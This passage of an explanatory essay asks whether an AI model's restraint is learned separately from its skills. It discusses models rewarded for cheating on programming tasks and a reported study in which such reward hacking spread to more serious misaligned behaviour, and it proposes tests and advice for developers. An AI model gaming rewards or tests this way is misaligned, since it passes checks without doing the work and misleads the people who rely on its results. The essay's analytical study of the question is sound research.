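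Suppose developers reward a model for cheating on a few programming tasks. If the model has a means-end core, it learns that cheating is rewarded on those tasks, but it has no obvious reason to behave worse where bad behaviour gains it nothing. If it instead learned its restraint along with its skills, the damage could spread much further. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This favours the second reading, as do the experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. The study is not decisive, because training a model to cheat might also weaken a general restraint that developers had added.

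A direct test would compare the same model after it has learned to predict text, after reinforcement learning that rewards results, and after training in restraint. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 is a poor substitute, because outsiders don't know everything that Anthropic changed between them. Results from the first stage would be hard to interpret, because a model that has only learned to predict text can continue a story about a burglar as readily as one about an honest accountant. Its restraint would depend heavily on which character the researchers asked it to play.

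The readings also lead to different advice for developers. If restraint is added to skill separately, developers have to keep strengthening it as their models become more skilled, and they should expect trouble whenever a model finds a means nobody thought to forbid. If skill and restraint come from the same training, developers can do more by changing what they reward, for instance by removing tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.
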